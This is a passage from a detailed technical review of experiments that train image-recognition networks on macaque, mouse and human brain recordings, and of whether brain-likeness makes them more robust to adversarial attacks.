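But that kind of rescaling doesn't make a network robust. Doubling the response to animals doubles the gap between pictures with and without animals, but it also doubles the shift that an attacker can produce. The loss also doesn't include any attacked images, so two networks could respond identically to every recorded picture, and have identical CKA, while differing greatly in how much their responses change when someone alters a pixel. If fine-tuning on CKA improves robustness, it does so as a side effect of how the network changes its features to fit the recordings.

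### Similarity on new animals and new images

A network might learn quirks of the particular neurons near one monkey's electrodes. Dapello and colleagues therefore measured IT similarity on animals whose recordings were not used in training, using two image sets with different statistics. The fine-tuned networks matched these animals better than before. MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* adds that the improvement held when both the monkey and the images were new to the network. James DiCarlo, who led the group, had considered it an open question whether researchers could currently collect enough neural data to guide a network's training.

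The group varied the training conditions to produce many versions of the network with a range of IT similarity scores, so they could test whether robustness rose with similarity. This is better evidence than a correlation across networks that other people built for other purposes, because the experimenters decided how each network was trained. Still, training a network more strongly to match IT may also change its other properties, and any of those changes could be responsible for the robustness.

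### The gain under attack

The fine-tuned networks classified more images correctly under attack than a similar network trained without neural data. *Towards an Artificial Visual System More Like the Primate Visual System* (Dapello, 2022), the dissertation that includes this work, reports that IT similarity correlates strongly with both robustness and agreement with human error patterns.

The main figure uses PGD attacks with an epsilon of 1/1020, the same quarter of a pixel step as in the VOneNet study. For such a tiny epsilon, a straight-line approximation describes the attack fairly well:

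L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₘ|)

Here g₁ to gₘ are the gradients of the loss with respect to each of the m pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, so at 1/1020 the attacker can raise the loss by about 148 times the average size of a gradient. A network can therefore withstand many of these attacks if its gradients are slightly smaller or it gets answers right by a slightly larger margin. The same improvement helps much less at 4/255, where the attacker can change each pixel value by sixteen times as much, and the VOneResNet50's protection had almost vanished at that strength.

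The same figure includes an adversarially trained CORnet-S as a reference. That is a demanding comparison, since adversarial training uses the same attack as the test and needs no monkey data. Adversarial training can also protect a network against much larger changes, as it did in Su and Kempe's experiments at an epsilon 32 times as large, so matching IT is no substitute for it. DiCarlo told MIT News that stronger attacks could still fool the fine-tuned model, and added that they can fool people as well. But people don't misclassify images because of changes smaller than one step of pixel value, so the comparison with people is barely relevant to attacks of the size in the main figure.

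PGD is probably an adequate attack for this network, at least at that strength. CORnet-S adds no noise, so it doesn't have the shifting gradients that made VOneNets hard to evaluate. Fine-tuning could still have masked the gradients in another way. CKA ignores the overall scale of a layer's activity, so fine-tuning might enlarge that activity until the network's output probabilities were all close to 0 or 1, which can leave PGD with gradients near zero. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD whose loss is unaffected by this kind of scaling, and running it would settle the matter with little extra computation. The small epsilon is the more serious limitation. A gain at 1/1020 shows that the network has become less sensitive to very small changes in each image, but the gain could disappear at the strengths that security researchers normally test.

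### Mistakes more like those of people

The fine-tuned networks also matched people more closely in which images they named correctly and which they got wrong, and the more similar a network was to IT, the closer the match. Robustness doesn't guarantee such agreement, since *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which robust networks still differed from humans in their patterns of errors. So the change in behaviour is some evidence that training on the recordings did more than make the networks generally less sensitive to small disturbances.

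### Why the gains stopped at the recorded categories

Dapello and colleagues found that the improvements in robustness and in agreement with people carried over to images with quite different statistics, as long as the images showed the same kinds of object. The improvements did not extend to object categories that the monkeys had not seen during the training recordings.

So the fine-tuning probably did not improve the network's vision in general. If its early layers had become less sensitive to the fine patterns that attackers exploit, the network should have become more robust for bicycles as well as bears, since those layers process both alike. The VOneBlock did improve robustness across ImageNet's thousand categories. The fine-tuning seems instead to have changed how the network's later layers represent the ten recorded categories.

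The loss suggests how that might happen. If IT cortex responded identically to all pictures of bears, identically to all pictures of elephants, and so on, with every two categories equally far apart, a network could reach a CKA of 1 with it only by mapping each category to a single point and spacing the points evenly. An attacker would then often have to change an image more to move it from one category to another. Real IT activity also reflects an object's position, size and shape, so its clusters would be less tidy. But with only ten categories, a good part of the similarity between images must come from whether they show the same kind of thing. That target gives the network no guidance on how to represent objects outside those categories, such as bicycles.

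A more hopeful explanation is that ten categories are too small a sample of what IT can represent. If so, recordings made with a wider variety of objects should extend the benefit, and Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural data sets. Either way, a network could score higher on IT similarity measured with these pictures without being more robust on most objects.

### Did the recordings do the work?

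Fine-tuning gives a network extra images, extra training and a second objective, any of which might help even without the monkey recordings. The group therefore trained control networks on two false targets. One replaced the recordings with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The other kept the real recordings but shuffled the images, so the response to a bear might be paired with a picture of a chair.

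If the random target has many columns, all its images are about equally dissimilar, so training the network to match it encourages the network to spread images out evenly. The shuffled target keeps all the statistics of the real responses, including their eigenspectrum, and breaks only the link between each response and its image. Both controls keep the same images and form of loss, so if the correctly paired recordings outperform both, neither extra images nor the presence of a CKA term can fully explain the advantage.

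Neither control can show that the useful information was specific to brains, though. Shuffling responses across the whole image set breaks their link to categories as well as to individual images. If most of the benefit came from making the network represent images of the same category more similarly, a target built from category labels might have provided it without any recordings. A stricter control would shuffle responses only among images of the same category. If training on the unshuffled responses still worked better, that would show that the finer detail of IT activity mattered.

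Another trap is using shuffled recordings as the only control, as experiments by Jain and colleagues (June 2026) show. They trained CORnet-Z, a shallower relative of CORnet-S, to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-100 while matching macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT. One of their losses was deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA), which passes the network's activity and the recordings through two small extra networks and rewards correlation between the outputs. With DCCA, shuffling the recordings made the network far less accurate on all 19 kinds of image corruption they tested. Yet with correctly paired recordings from all three areas, it was no more robust than a network trained without any neural data. The real recordings seemed to help only because the shuffled ones had made the network worse. Dapello and colleagues avoid this trap because they also compared their networks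 with one that had no neural training.

### Later extensions

*Monkey upload* is the closest follow-up from 2026, but it tests robustness to blur, fog, compression and similar image damage rather than to adversarial attacks. Matching IT alone with DCCA reliably improved performance on only two of the 19 corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression. The best loss was VICReg, which makes the network's and the brain's responses to an image more similar while keeping the features varied and distinct from one another. Applied to all three areas, it helped with contrast, saturation, fog and frost. Shuffling the recordings made it worse on nine corruptions, including three of those four, so the pairing of images with responses mattered. A third loss, InfoNCE, helped only with contrast and worked just as well on shuffled data.

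Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results were weaker than those of the earlier CORnet-S study. They used different losses and a shallower network that was not pretrained on ImageNet, and the earlier study's simple pictures of ten kinds of object may have produced more consistent responses. DCCA, unlike the CKA loss, also uses extra networks. These may also have weakened the results, because they can absorb part of the mismatch between the vision network and the brain, leaving less for the vision network to correct.

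Djambazovska's master's thesis, *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (2023), comes closer to repeating the original finding with another architecture. Djambazovska fine-tuned AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, using recordings from more than 4,300 IT sites in five macaques. The training set contained 50,000 images from each of three animals, and the other two animals were used only for testing. Instead of using CKA, the network learned to predict each site's response directly, and one version also continued to train on ImageNet classification. The fine-tuned network matched IT better in the held-out animals and was more robust to image distortions and adversarial attacks.

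Djambazovska's control network received the same amount of additional training on ImageNet alone. This helps rule out extra classification training as the explanation for the gain, but it doesn't test whether another demanding target would have worked as well. The images are perhaps the most useful part of the study. They resembled the broad mixture in ImageNet, and the benefits appeared in tests on ImageNet photographs, as one would expect if the narrow range of recorded objects had limited the earlier gains.

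Both CORnet-S and AlexNet gave positive results under adversarial attack, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one design. But both are small convolutional networks by current standards, and CORnet-S is an unusually favourable starting point. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found that it matches brain recordings well after very little training, while vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, need far more data to match them as well.

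Gokce and colleagues also fine-tuned a small vision transformer on macaque IT recordings, alternating batches of neural data with batches of ImageNet photographs. Its average brain similarity score over several data sets rose moderately, and was still rising when they had used all the available recordings. Shuffling the pairs of images and responses lowered the score. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on ImageNet somewhat. Earlier work had found that training on recordings can raise a network's similarity to the brain in general, which is a precondition for any benefit to robustness, and this experiment extends that finding to a modern architecture. Other groups have used mouse V1 as the target instead, and *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (Lu and Wang, 2025) uses human brain scans. Researchers have also used the log-CKA loss to test whether matching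 IT helps a network recognise objects in unfamiliar styles of image.

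## Mouse and human recordings as training targets, and the control targets

The macaque IT experiments did not settle whether making a network more robust requires brain recordings or only a training target that groups images sensibly. Experiments with mouse V1 recordings and human fMRI come closer to an answer because they compared more kinds of target. In both, researchers trained a network to classify images and also to reproduce numbers derived from brain recordings. For the controls, they replaced those numbers with scrambled or random ones or, in the mouse work, with numbers computed from the images alone.

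### Turning noisy mouse recordings into a target

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. They showed 100 of the photographs ten times and the rest only once, to cover as many images as possible.

They wanted to know how similarly V1 responded to any two images. They multiplied each neuron's responses by its signal-to-noise ratio, so that unreliable neurons counted for little. They then subtracted the average response over all images, r̄, and took the cosine of the angle between the responses to images i and j:

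S(i, j) = (rᵢ − r̄) · (rⱼ − r̄) / (‖rᵢ − r̄‖ × ‖rⱼ − r̄‖)

S is 1 if the two images produce the same pattern of activity, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Similarities based on single viewings were very noisy. For the repeated photographs, they correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over all viewings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph and from the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the same averages. The predictions contain no random noise, and including the mouse's behaviour helps separate the effects of running and eye movements from those of the photograph. The final target was a table of predicted similarities for the 5,000 photographs shown once, averaged over eight recording sessions.

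The vision network thus learned from a model's estimate of V1 activity. When trained on the raw similarities instead, it improved much less on noisy images. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recordings, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. But the predictive model is an artificial network trained under strong constraints that favour simple features, and it may explain some of the improvement.

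### The similarity loss

The vision network was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50 used in the VOneNet study. It alternated between classifying greyscale CIFAR-10 images and processing pairs of photographs that the mice had seen. For each pair, the loss was

total loss = classification loss + α × [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

where α sets the weight of the brain target. The arctanh function stretches differences near 1 and −1. If the mouse similarity is 0.95 and the network's is 0.90, the penalty is about 50 times as large as for 0.05 and 0. The loss is therefore strictest about pairs that V1 treats as nearly the same.

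Nobody knows in advance which layer should correspond to mouse V1, so S_network is a weighted average of the similarities in five layers, and the network learns the weights. The weights usually concentrated on a single layer, most often an early one.

Li and colleagues matched similarities rather than predicting the neurons' responses because a weighted sum, as in linear predictivity, can hide many differences between the network and the brain.

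### How much the mouse target helped

The network trained with the mouse target classified about 50 per cent of images correctly under the strongest random noise, compared with about 20 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18. Li and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, searching for the smallest change that made the network misclassify each of 1,000 images. PGD limited the largest change to any pixel, and another gradient-based attack limited the Euclidean size of the change. The table gives the medians, with the largest pixel change converted to steps on the 0–255 scale.

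| Training target | Largest pixel change (steps) | Euclidean size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Features of VGG19, an ordinary classifier | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Shuffling gives each pair of images the similarity that belongs to some other pair. The shuffled target still produced about half of the gain on both measures, so only the other half can depend on how V1 responds to particular images. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) describe this study's shuffled target as not yielding "similar benefits". That is fair if it means the benefit was smaller, but the shuffled target did have some benefit.

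The gains were also small in absolute terms. Even with the mouse target, a change of less than one step was enough to fool the network on a typical image, compared with about 7.4 steps for an adversarially trained network.

A follow-up paper, *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), reported a larger effect. The smallest change that fooled the network averaged 1.34 steps for the ordinary network and 3.09 for the mouse-trained one. These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which takes a larger change. The baseline was also an ordinary network rather than a shuffled control, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the mouse data. The paper also tested a network that Safarani and colleagues had trained to predict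 macaque V1 responses. Fooling that network took an average change of 2.64 steps, compared with 1.93 for its own baseline.

### A preference for coarse patterns

Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 that much of the benefit came from low spatial frequencies, the coarse patterns of light and dark that remain when an image is blurred. They tested this with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. As they raised the dividing frequency, the hybrid contained more of the first photograph, and the network's label eventually switched from the second photograph to the first. The ordinary network switched when the dividing frequency reached 53 per cent of the highest frequency the image could contain. The mouse-trained network switched at 37 per cent, so it needed less detail from the first photograph.

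The shift was smaller in the macaque-trained network, from 43 to 38 per cent. This fits the tuning of the two animals' neurons. At the image sizes used in the experiments, a typical mouse V1 neuron responded most strongly to patterns of about 2.7 cycles per image (2.7 light–dark repeats across the picture), while a macaque neuron responded most strongly to about 16.

If a preference for coarse patterns is what matters, blurring the input is a simpler way to produce it than training on brain recordings. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10, and this network also became more robust to adversarial attacks and image corruptions.

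### Pixel similarity in place of mouse recordings

*Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024), a short conference paper, posed a more direct challenge. Attias and colleagues kept the loss from the 2019 mouse study and replaced only its target. The new target was the cosine between two images' lists of pixel values, after subtracting the mean. A longer version, *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, reports a correlation of 0.83 between this pixel similarity and the predicted mouse similarity, so pixel similarity alone accounts for about 69 per cent of the variance in the mouse target.

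Using pixel similarity directly made the network more robust to random noise and to one adversarial attack, but not to another. A thresholded version worked better. If p is the pixel similarity of two images and T is a threshold between 0 and 1, the target is

- 1 if p > T
- −1 if p < −T
- 0 otherwise

In most experiments T was 0.8 and α was 10. Because arctanh is infinite at 1 and −1, the program used values very slightly closer to zero.

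The threshold probably helps because of how it treats near-copies. Suppose an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pixel similarity of the clean and noisy versions is then about

0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.93

A network trained to match pixel similarity keeps a pair like this slightly apart. A network trained on the thresholded target learns to give such a pair almost the same representation, and to give unrelated photographs unrelated representations. Training includes no noisy copies, so the network has to generalize to them from pairs of different photographs. Attias and colleagues found that the earliest layer was mostly responsible for this.

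They tested the networks only with black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the network's weights or gradients:

| Test | How it works | Thresholded pixel target |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds random values to the pixels | Helped, about as much as the mouse target against Gaussian noise |
| Transferred FGSM | Takes one large gradient step on an ordinary network, then shows the result to the network under test | Helped |
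| Boundary Attack | Starts from a badly altered image and moves towards the original while the answer stays wrong | Helped, about as much as the mouse target |
| SimBA | Makes one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer | Did not help, and neither did the mouse target |

The pixel target also improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fine-grained noise, and made networks rely more on coarse patterns, as the mouse target had. As few as 100 images gave a worthwhile gain. The images could come from CIFAR-10 itself, so the method needed no outside data.

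This is good evidence that the two targets protect a network in much the same way, since they succeed and fail on the same attacks. But the tests were fairly easy. The Boundary Attack normally needs thousands of steps to find a small change, and in the main comparisons it ran for only 50. Attias and colleagues also chose T and α partly by checking which values improved robustness. The original mouse study used PGD with full access to the network, and running the same attack on the pixel-trained networks would show whether the match holds against a stronger attack.

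### Guidance from seven areas of the human brain

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked whether later visual areas make better training targets than V1. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at thousands of everyday photographs. The main results come from one participant and 9,841 images, and data from three other participants showed a similar pattern.

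The seven areas were V1, V2, V4 and four areas further along: LO and TO on the side of the brain, and VO and PHC on its underside. For each area, Shao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict the fMRI response to an image. This predictor then supplied targets for photographs that the participant had never seen. A separate ResNet-18 learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 50 categories while also reproducing the predictor's output through an extra layer:

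total loss = classification loss + α × ‖network's prediction − predictor's output‖²

This is the more lenient kind of target that Li and colleagues avoided in 2019. The researchers removed the extra layer before attacking the network.

There were four control networks. One had no brain target, and another copied the output of an untrained predictor with random weights. The other two were shuffled controls, which used the trained V1 and TO predictors, but the predictor processed a different photograph from the one the network was classifying.

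Under PGD attack, all seven brain-guided networks kept a larger share of their normal accuracy than the four controls, which were about equally fragile. Among the seven, robustness was lowest with guidance from V1 and V2, higher with V4, higher again with LO, VO and PHC, and highest with TO. The order was much the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks. It also held when the networks supplied features for writing image captions, and on CIFAR-100, although the gains there were smaller. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

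Shao and colleagues tested whether any method that makes a network less sensitive to its input could have done as well. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so that their loss changed about as gradually around each image as the guided networks' loss did. They then tested all the networks on adversarial images made for the ordinary network. At similar levels of sensitivity, the guided networks resisted these images better. But transferred attacks work best on networks that resemble the one they were made for, and the guided networks' representations had moved further from the ordinary network's. Some of their advantage may therefore come from being different from that network rather than from being harder to attack.

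The ranking of the areas is less certain than the difference between guided and control networks. TO had the clearest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why it ranked first. TO is also better known for responding to motion than for recognising objects, so it is an odd choice for the top of an object-recognition hierarchy.

Shao and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025, under the title *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, and proposed an explanation based on category manifolds. A category manifold is the region that a brain area's responses occupy when a person sees many images of one kind of thing. In later areas, these regions were more compact and easier to separate with flat boundaries. The guided networks acquired the same properties, and these properties predicted how robust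 the networks became. Training networks on the manifolds alone reproduced, at least qualitatively, the rise in robustness from early to late areas.

### Testing spatial frequency as the explanation

The human-guided networks might also owe their robustness to a change in the spatial frequencies they rely on, as Li and colleagues had proposed for the mouse-trained ones. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this for low frequencies and for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which they call the human channel. Earlier experiments had found that noise badly disrupts human object recognition in this band but has little effect outside it. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cycle in the band spans four to eight pixels.

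They first attacked each network with PGD and measured how the successful changes were distributed across frequencies. When the total size of the changes is limited, an attack concentrates them at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, so they show which frequencies the network relies on. They then computed the rank correlation between the shift towards each frequency band and the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls.

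| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 suggests that the human channel is the explanation. To test this, the researchers trained new networks to rely on chosen bands without using brain data. Any image can be described as a sum of striped patterns, each with a strength and a position. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, they randomised the positions of the patterns outside the chosen band but kept their strengths. In those images, only the chosen band carried useful information about shape, so the network had to learn to use it.

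The training increased reliance on the human channel but made the networks less robust, and the stronger version reduced robustness more. Training on low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, even though it shifted the networks' reliance much further than brain guidance had. Training on both bands also left the networks less robust than the baseline. In a separate test, scrambling only the human channel during training reduced robustness less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies did.

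Shao and colleagues also used RSA to test whether these networks had become more brain-like. They compared each network's last layer before classification with one participant's V1, V4 and TO, using 1,000 images from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Most of the frequency-trained networks scored about the same as the baseline. Only the strongest training with a mixture of low-frequency filters modestly raised the match to V1 and V4, and no version clearly improved the match to TO. The brain-guided networks scored much higher, which is expected because they were trained on the same participant's scans.

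So the frequency shift in the human-guided networks looks mostly like a by-product of whatever made them robust. Li and colleagues may still be right about the mouse-trained networks. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they can't contain patterns finer than 16 cycles per image, which rules out the human channel. Mouse V1 also favours much coarser patterns than human vision. The methods differ too, since Li and colleagues built the blur into the network, whereas Shao and colleagues changed the training images. Shao and colleagues point out that a built-in blur also alters the gradients an attacker uses, which makes its benefit harder to interpret.

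### What the shuffled and pixel targets leave open

The main control results from the two lines of work seem to point in opposite directions:

| | Mouse V1 | Human fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| What the network copies | Similarities between pairs of images | Responses to single images |
| Shuffled brain target | About half of the gain under attack (Li and colleagues) | No clear gain (Shao and colleagues) |
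| Target made without brain data | Thresholded pixel similarity did about as well as the mouse target under black-box attack (Attias and colleagues) | An untrained predictor gave no clear gain (Shao and colleagues) |

The results are compatible because, as with macaque IT, the failure of a shuffled target shows only that the target has to fit the image, not that it has to come from a brain. In the mouse work, pixel similarity, which always fits the image, brought a similar gain without any recordings.

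Pixel similarity is unlikely to explain the human results. Of all the areas, V1 should have the responses that follow the pixels most closely, but it gave one of the smallest gains. The untrained predictor is also a rough test of this explanation, because even a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar images.

Category structure is a better candidate. Later areas group images by category more strongly, and category manifolds alone were enough to reproduce the pattern of gains. But those manifolds still came from brain recordings, so the best control would be an artificial target made without brain data. It would have as many dimensions as the TO target, and its categories would be as compact and as easy to separate, but their arrangement would come from labels or an ordinary classifier. It would also need to be as predictable from the image as the TO responses,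 since TO's clear signal may be part of its advantage. The experiment would then compare networks trained on each target under the same attacks.

If they proved equally robust, compact and well-separated categories would be enough to produce that robustness, and engineers could create them without brain scans. If the TO-trained networks were clearly more robust, the recordings would have to contain something useful beyond category structure. The within-category shuffle suggested above for macaque IT could then show whether the extra benefit came from the responses to individual images or from the arrangement of the categories.

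## A comparison of 144 networks on 105 benchmarks

The training experiments show that some brain targets make some networks harder to attack, but they don't test whether existing networks with higher brain similarity scores tend to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues ran the broadest test of that correlation, using AutoAttack on networks from the Brain-Score library and comparing the results with the library's scores. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues found that one V1 score explained 72 per cent of the variance in robust accuracy across 30 networks. In Hoak and colleagues' larger sample, the average neural score explained at most 9.4 per cent.

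### From 434 networks to 144

The library had scores for 434 networks, but its public registry contained only 240 of them. Hoak and colleagues removed 89 of those, either because they were incompatible with ImageNet (some took video as input, for example) or because gradient masking seemed to prevent the attack from running. They also removed the seven VOneNets, apparently affected by gradient masking too, which left 144 networks.

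Most of the 144 networks are convolutional, and the rest include vision transformers and hybrids of the two. Some had adversarial training, and others had training that encouraged them to recognise objects by shape. The filtering probably removed some networks with unusual defences, so the results mainly concern ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones.

### What the benchmarks contain

One of the library's 106 benchmarks gave no usable score for any of these networks. The other 105 fall into three groups:

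| Group | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 37 | 10 linear predictivity scores for monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT; 5 RSA scores for human fMRI; 22 tests of V1 tuning |
| Behavioural | 43 | 17 measures of error consistency with people on altered images; 26 other comparisons with human behaviour, such as the effect of breaking up a silhouette |
| Engineering | 25 | 23 measures of accuracy, on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, sketches and so on; 2 measures of reliance on shape |

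Unlike the other neural benchmarks, the V1 tuning tests don't compare responses to individual images. One of them finds what share of a network's units prefer each angle of stripe, then compares those shares with published figures for V1 neurons. A network could pass even if none of its units responded to individual images the way any recorded neuron did. Strictly speaking, then, the 22 V1 tuning tests among the 37 neural benchmarks aren't brain similarity scores.

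### Weak averages at weak attack strengths

Hoak and colleagues attacked images from ImageNet's validation set at epsilons of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The smallest is the quarter-step attack that Dapello and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of variance in robust accuracy that each group's average score explained:

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
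| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 (not significant) |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 (not significant) |

Even the 9.4 per cent has little practical use. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, so knowing a network's neural score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robust accuracy by only about 5 per cent (√(1 − 0.094) ≈ 0.95).

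Hoak and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the 2.9 per cent figure, but an R² of 0.029 across 144 networks would give a p-value of about 0.04, which is just significant by their standard. Their p-values are consistent with a sample of about 115 to 120 networks, perhaps because some networks lacked scores. The relationship is very weak in either case.

Noise in the scores might make the relationship look weaker than it is. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that diverse vision models matched human brain responses to videos about equally well, and measurement error can easily obscure small real differences. If half the variation in the average neural score were noise, the underlying correlation at the smallest epsilon would be about 0.44 (0.31 / √0.5), which would still explain only 19 per cent of the variance.

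Accuracy on clean images could have the opposite effect and make the relationship look stronger than it is. A network that classifies 80 per cent of clean images correctly and loses half of those under attack has a robust accuracy of 40 per cent, the same as a network that starts at 60 per cent and loses a third. Dapello and colleagues also divided robust accuracy by clean accuracy to correct for this, but Hoak and colleagues report only robust accuracy. The influence of clean accuracy may explain why the engineering average predicted robust accuracy best for the weakest attack, since nearly all the engineering benchmarks measure accuracy.

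The choice of networks makes this problem worse. A February 2025 version of the study by Hoak and colleagues lists the 118 networks it used, and the names of nine indicate training on only 1, 10 or 100 images per category. A network trained on one image per category will do badly on nearly every benchmark and under every attack. A few such networks can produce a positive correlation unrelated to resemblance to a brain.

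All three attacks are also much weaker than those in most security research on ImageNet, which usually uses an epsilon of 4/255. Kong and colleagues, for example, trained one of their networks to withstand changes of that size. Hoak and colleagues chose smaller values so that robust accuracy would vary widely between networks. But ordinary networks fail on nearly every image at 1/255, as they did in the 2020 study. The correlation at that strength therefore mainly reflects whether adversarially trained networks have higher scores than the rest.

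### How averaging can hide or distort a relationship

Brain-Score's overall score averages a neural score and a behavioural score. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, found that the behavioural score explained 95.25 per cent of the variance in the overall score, while the neural score explained only 33.33 per cent. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100.) The cause is that behavioural scores vary more from network to network. Suppose the behavioural scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the neural scores one of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated. The behavioural scores then account for

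0.15² / (0.15² + 0.05²) = 90 per cent

of the variance in the average, even though both have the same nominal weight. The two networks that ranked highest overall came only 71st and 75th on the neural score.

Hoak and colleagues avoided this by analysing the three groups separately, but their neural average has a similar problem. They report averaging across all the benchmarks in each group. If they weighted all 37 neural benchmarks equally, the V1 tuning tests would make up 59 per cent of the average, which would then mainly measure tuning in V1. Brain-Score's neural score gives more weight to similarity in later areas, because it averages within V1, V2, V4 and IT first and then averages those four results, so the V1 benchmarks together count for a quarter.

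The benchmarks also agree poorly with one another. Across 80 networks and 69 metrics, Ahlert and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.198. They also measured how well networks predict which of three pictures people will pick as the odd one out. These scores agreed better with V1 scores than with IT scores or other behavioural measures, which is strange because the task depends on what the pictures show. Another metric, how closely the image regions that networks rely on match those that people rely on, didn't correlate significantly with any other. Those two results come from only 42 networks, so the sample may have been too small to detect moderate correlations.

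Low agreement affects what an average can reveal. Suppose we rescale k benchmarks to have the same spread. If their mean correlation with robust accuracy is r, and their mean correlation with one another is ρ, their average correlates with robust accuracy at

k × r / √[k + k(k − 1)ρ]

When 37 benchmarks have an average pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.2, their average score's correlation with robust accuracy is about 2.1r, where r is the mean of their individual correlations with robust accuracy. If 25 of those individual correlations were 0.3 and the other 12 were −0.3, r would be about 0.105. The average score would then correlate with robust accuracy at only 0.22 and explain 5 per cent of its variance. So the weak result for the neural average doesn't rule out stronger relationships for particular benchmarks.

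The networks' ranking also depends on how the metrics are averaged. When Ahlert and colleagues ranked the networks on each metric and averaged the ranks, the resulting order correlated at only 0.47 with Brain-Score's usual one. Putting the metrics on a common scale before averaging changed the order much less, with a correlation of 0.92. Ahlert and colleagues didn't consider the changes dramatic, but warned that they could matter a lot for anyone correlating brain-likeness with something else.

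### Which benchmarks predicted robust accuracy

Hoak and colleagues next computed the rank correlation between each benchmark and robust accuracy. V4 and IT scores were the best neural predictors at the two smaller epsilons. At 1/255, the strongest positive predictor was linear predictivity for monkey V2 responses to images of natural textures. The fMRI benchmarks typically had the most negative correlations.

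The colour scale in their chart of these correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4. If no values fall outside that range, even the best benchmark explains at most about 16 per cent of the variance in the networks' ranks, which is well above the average but far below the 72 per cent from 2020.

With 105 benchmarks, some will correlate with robust accuracy by chance, and Hoak and colleagues report no correction for this. With 144 independent networks and 105 unrelated benchmarks, the largest chance correlation would typically be about 0.23 in size, so correlations near 0.4 would be hard to attribute to chance. But many of the networks are related. The 118 networks in the earlier version include nine variants of ReAlnet, itself a version of CORnet-S, and more than a dozen ConvNeXt models. If the 144 networks carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the largest chance correlation would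 typically be about 0.42.

The two versions of the study also differ. The February 2025 version reported higher figures for the averages, with neural benchmarks explaining up to 13 per cent of the variance, behavioural ones 7.1 per cent and engineering ones 27 per cent. The neural result was significant at all three epsilons. For individual benchmarks, that version used Pearson correlations and described those of the neural group as positive and more stable as epsilon grew, and those of the engineering group as mixed. The later version uses rank correlations and reverses the two descriptions. The averages are weak predictors overall in both versions, but I would not rely on the detailed ranking of benchmarks without a test on new networks.

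The V2 result is the most believable individual finding because it fits earlier work. The V2 recordings come from the same series of experiments as the V1 recordings that Dapello and colleagues used, and Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training improves the match to V1. If it also improves the match to V2, and adversarially trained networks account for most of the variation at 1/255, the V2 score would correlate with robust accuracy without causing it. The results for V4 and IT at smaller epsilons may partly reflect ordinary accuracy, which still varies a lot among networks that withstand those attacks.

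The negative fMRI results are hard to interpret. All five fMRI benchmarks use human data and RSA, whereas the linear predictivity benchmarks use monkey data, so the difference could come from the species, the recording method or the measure. Four of the five also come from a single study. Adversarial training might also contribute. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* found that it made models of fMRI responses more robust but less accurate at predicting brain activity.

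### Texture and shape

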